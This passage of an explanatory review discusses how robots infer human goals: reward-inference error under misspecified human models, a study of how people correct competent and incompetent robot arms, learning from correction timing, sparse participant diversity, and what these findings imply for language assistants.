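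### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No robot will have a perfect model of the people around it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small error in that model can cause a large error in the inferred goal when actions vary continuously, as movements do. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred goal is far from the true one.

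In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot infers from it whether they prefer low or high numbers. A pick of 0.9 suggests a preference for high numbers. People who prefer very low numbers, though, might be a billion times more likely than expected to pick a number within a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is narrow enough, this hardly changes their behaviour overall. But picking 0.9 would then be overwhelming evidence of a preference for low numbers, and the robot's inference would be badly wrong.

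Real people are unlikely to behave like this, and Hong and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for better-behaved cases. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the possible goals, to curve downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. This rules out actions that become less likely as the goal shifts in one direction and then more likely again as it shifts further. Under that condition,

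average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's real action probabilities are from the assumed ones. If better modelling halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error halves too.

Suppose the robot assumes that the endpoints of reaches follow a bell curve centred on the goal, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. One worker's reaches have the same spread but end on average 3 cm to the right, because the worker picks things up by the right-hand edge. Then c is 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25, the divergence is 3² ÷ (2 × 2²) = 1.125, and the limit is 8 × 1.125 = 9 cm². That corresponds to an error of 3 cm, exactly the error the robot makes. Early in a reach, when it is hard to infer the goal from the movement, c is small and the limit allows much larger errors.

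An error of 3 cm does little harm if the robot only needs a rough position. But if the robot has to choose between two bolts 5 cm apart, the same error can place a reach for the left bolt closer to the right one, and the robot picks the wrong bolt. The result limits the size of errors on a continuous scale, but a small error can still change a choice between separate objects.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated biases and on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. The proof assumes that a correct model would identify the goal uniquely, so it doesn't address the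 problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Hong and colleagues also warn that someone might rely on the limit where its conditions don't hold and infer a badly wrong goal without knowing it.

Larger errors in the robot's model of a person do more damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that irrational behaviour sometimes makes goals easier to infer, provided the robot has the right model of the irrationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted simulated person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to see. A robot that assumes the person can see both infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

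### Feedback depends on the robot

If observation isn't enough, a robot can let people correct it, but how they do so depends on how well it has performed so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised an arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. The researchers set the robot to fail in 75% of its attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. They told everyone that the robot was learning from the corrections, although it wasn't.

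The researchers expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. The opposite happened.

| | Weaker robot | Better robot |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary corrections that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful movements that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the path left at the correction (legible motion) | 4% | 16% |

People may have given the weaker robot the benefit of the doubt and held the better one to a higher standard. Legible motion did not significantly affect either kind of mistake, but the study had only ten people in each condition and could have missed an effect.

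Some learning methods treat a lack of correction as approval. With the weaker robot, 48 of the 64 movements were heading for failure. People failed to correct about five of these and left nearly all 16 successful ones alone. Calculated from these error rates, about 26% of the uncorrected movements were failures, compared with 1% for the better robot. The paper's own figures are 4% and 7%, which don't fit its other results. If the calculation is right, a lack of correction is least reliable as a sign of approval when the robot performs badly and most needs to learn.

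*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the timing of a correction also helps a robot infer the intended goal early, but adds little once the robot knows where the person finally let go of the gripper. People's decisions to step in depended on the whole movement so far, not only on the arm's position at that moment.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned both the content and the timing of corrections into comparisons. Wang assumed that the corrected path was better than the one the robot had planned, though not necessarily ideal, and that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse in the moments before the person stepped in. Wang then trained a neural network on 876 corrections to score the robot's behaviour consistently with these comparisons.

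Comparisons from after the intervention worked particularly well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons from before it were best for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of about one second. A model that combined the two kinds did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training.

The data came from the experiment with the weaker and the better robot. Wang reports 120 participants, while the original paper reports 60. The analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of a movement, which probably removed more corrections of the weaker robot, because people tended to correct it later. The robot never acted on what the network had learned. If it did and became more competent, people might start to correct it sooner and more often, and the learned pattern would no longer fit.

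### People missing from the data

Accuracy for new participants in the same experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model will work for a different workforce. *Integrating intention-based systems in human-robot interaction* (2023) reviewed 59 studies and describes their participants as diverse, with ages from the early twenties to the late sixties and some people with amputations. But it counts only "more than 200 individuals" in total, most of them men. If the true number is close to 200, the studies averaged three or four people each. In Bobu and colleagues' test of corrections, all 12 participants were aged 18 to 30, and ten had a technical background.

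An average over people can hide large errors, just as an average over joints can. Suppose a robot correctly predicts 95% of reaches by right-handed people but only 60% by left-handed people, who make up a tenth of the workforce. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but it mispredicts four in ten reaches by left-handed workers. Movements that are unfamiliar to the robot, like these, can also leave its safety margin miscalibrated.

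A worker with a tremor may get a low β, like a clumsy operator of Zurek and colleagues' robot arm, and receive less help even though their goal is clear.

### From reaching to other goals

All this evidence comes from simulations, recordings and laboratory tasks, so it doesn't show how often a misread intention injures someone at work. To identify such a case, an accident investigator would need to know that the robot had detected the person and what it had predicted they would do. A robot that simply stops when a laser scanner detects someone makes no such prediction, so misread intent can't cause an accident with it.

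One reason to expect similar failures in other AI systems is that reaching is an easy case. Only a few objects are within reach, and the hand soon arrives at one of them. Hoffman and colleagues think that even here, current models cannot capture the full complexity of the psychology behind people's movements. A system that tries to infer what someone wants from a career or a medical treatment must consider far more possible goals. The result may take years to appear, and the person may never learn whether another choice would have suited them better.

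But reaching is harder in one respect, because a robot arm may have to respond in a few tenths of a second, while an assistant that uses language can stop and ask. The assistant can also draw on information that a model of hand movements lacks, such as what people do with coffee cups, and it doesn't need a fixed list of goals. Its training text contains many explanations of why other people did things, so it may have learned many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people rely on. That seems plausible, though none of these experiments tests it.

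Asking people helps, but an answer is also behaviour that the system has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. If people treat assistants as they treated the robot arm, they will let some of a weak assistant's mistakes pass and object to things that a good one got right. Bobu and colleagues' warning about large sets of possible goals also applies, because a system that can describe almost any goal can find one that fits almost anything a person does. It will therefore rarely detect a mistake from a bad fit.

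Failures caused by lack of time probably matter less for such systems. Missing goals and misread biases remain a problem, and may be harder to notice because the outcome is seldom as clear as a hand closing on a cup.

An assistant could still test its model by predicting what a user will choose, or which parts of a draft they will change, and counting its errors. But this tests its model of the user's behaviour more than its model of their goals, since Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations also predict behaviour perfectly. When people reach for objects, the difference between the two is usually small, because they mostly want what they pick up. It is larger when people choose out of habit or without knowing the alternatives. If a worker always takes the nearest wheel because they have never noticed the better ones further away, a robot could predict every reach correctly and still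 bring them a wheel they wouldn't have chosen if they had known about the others.
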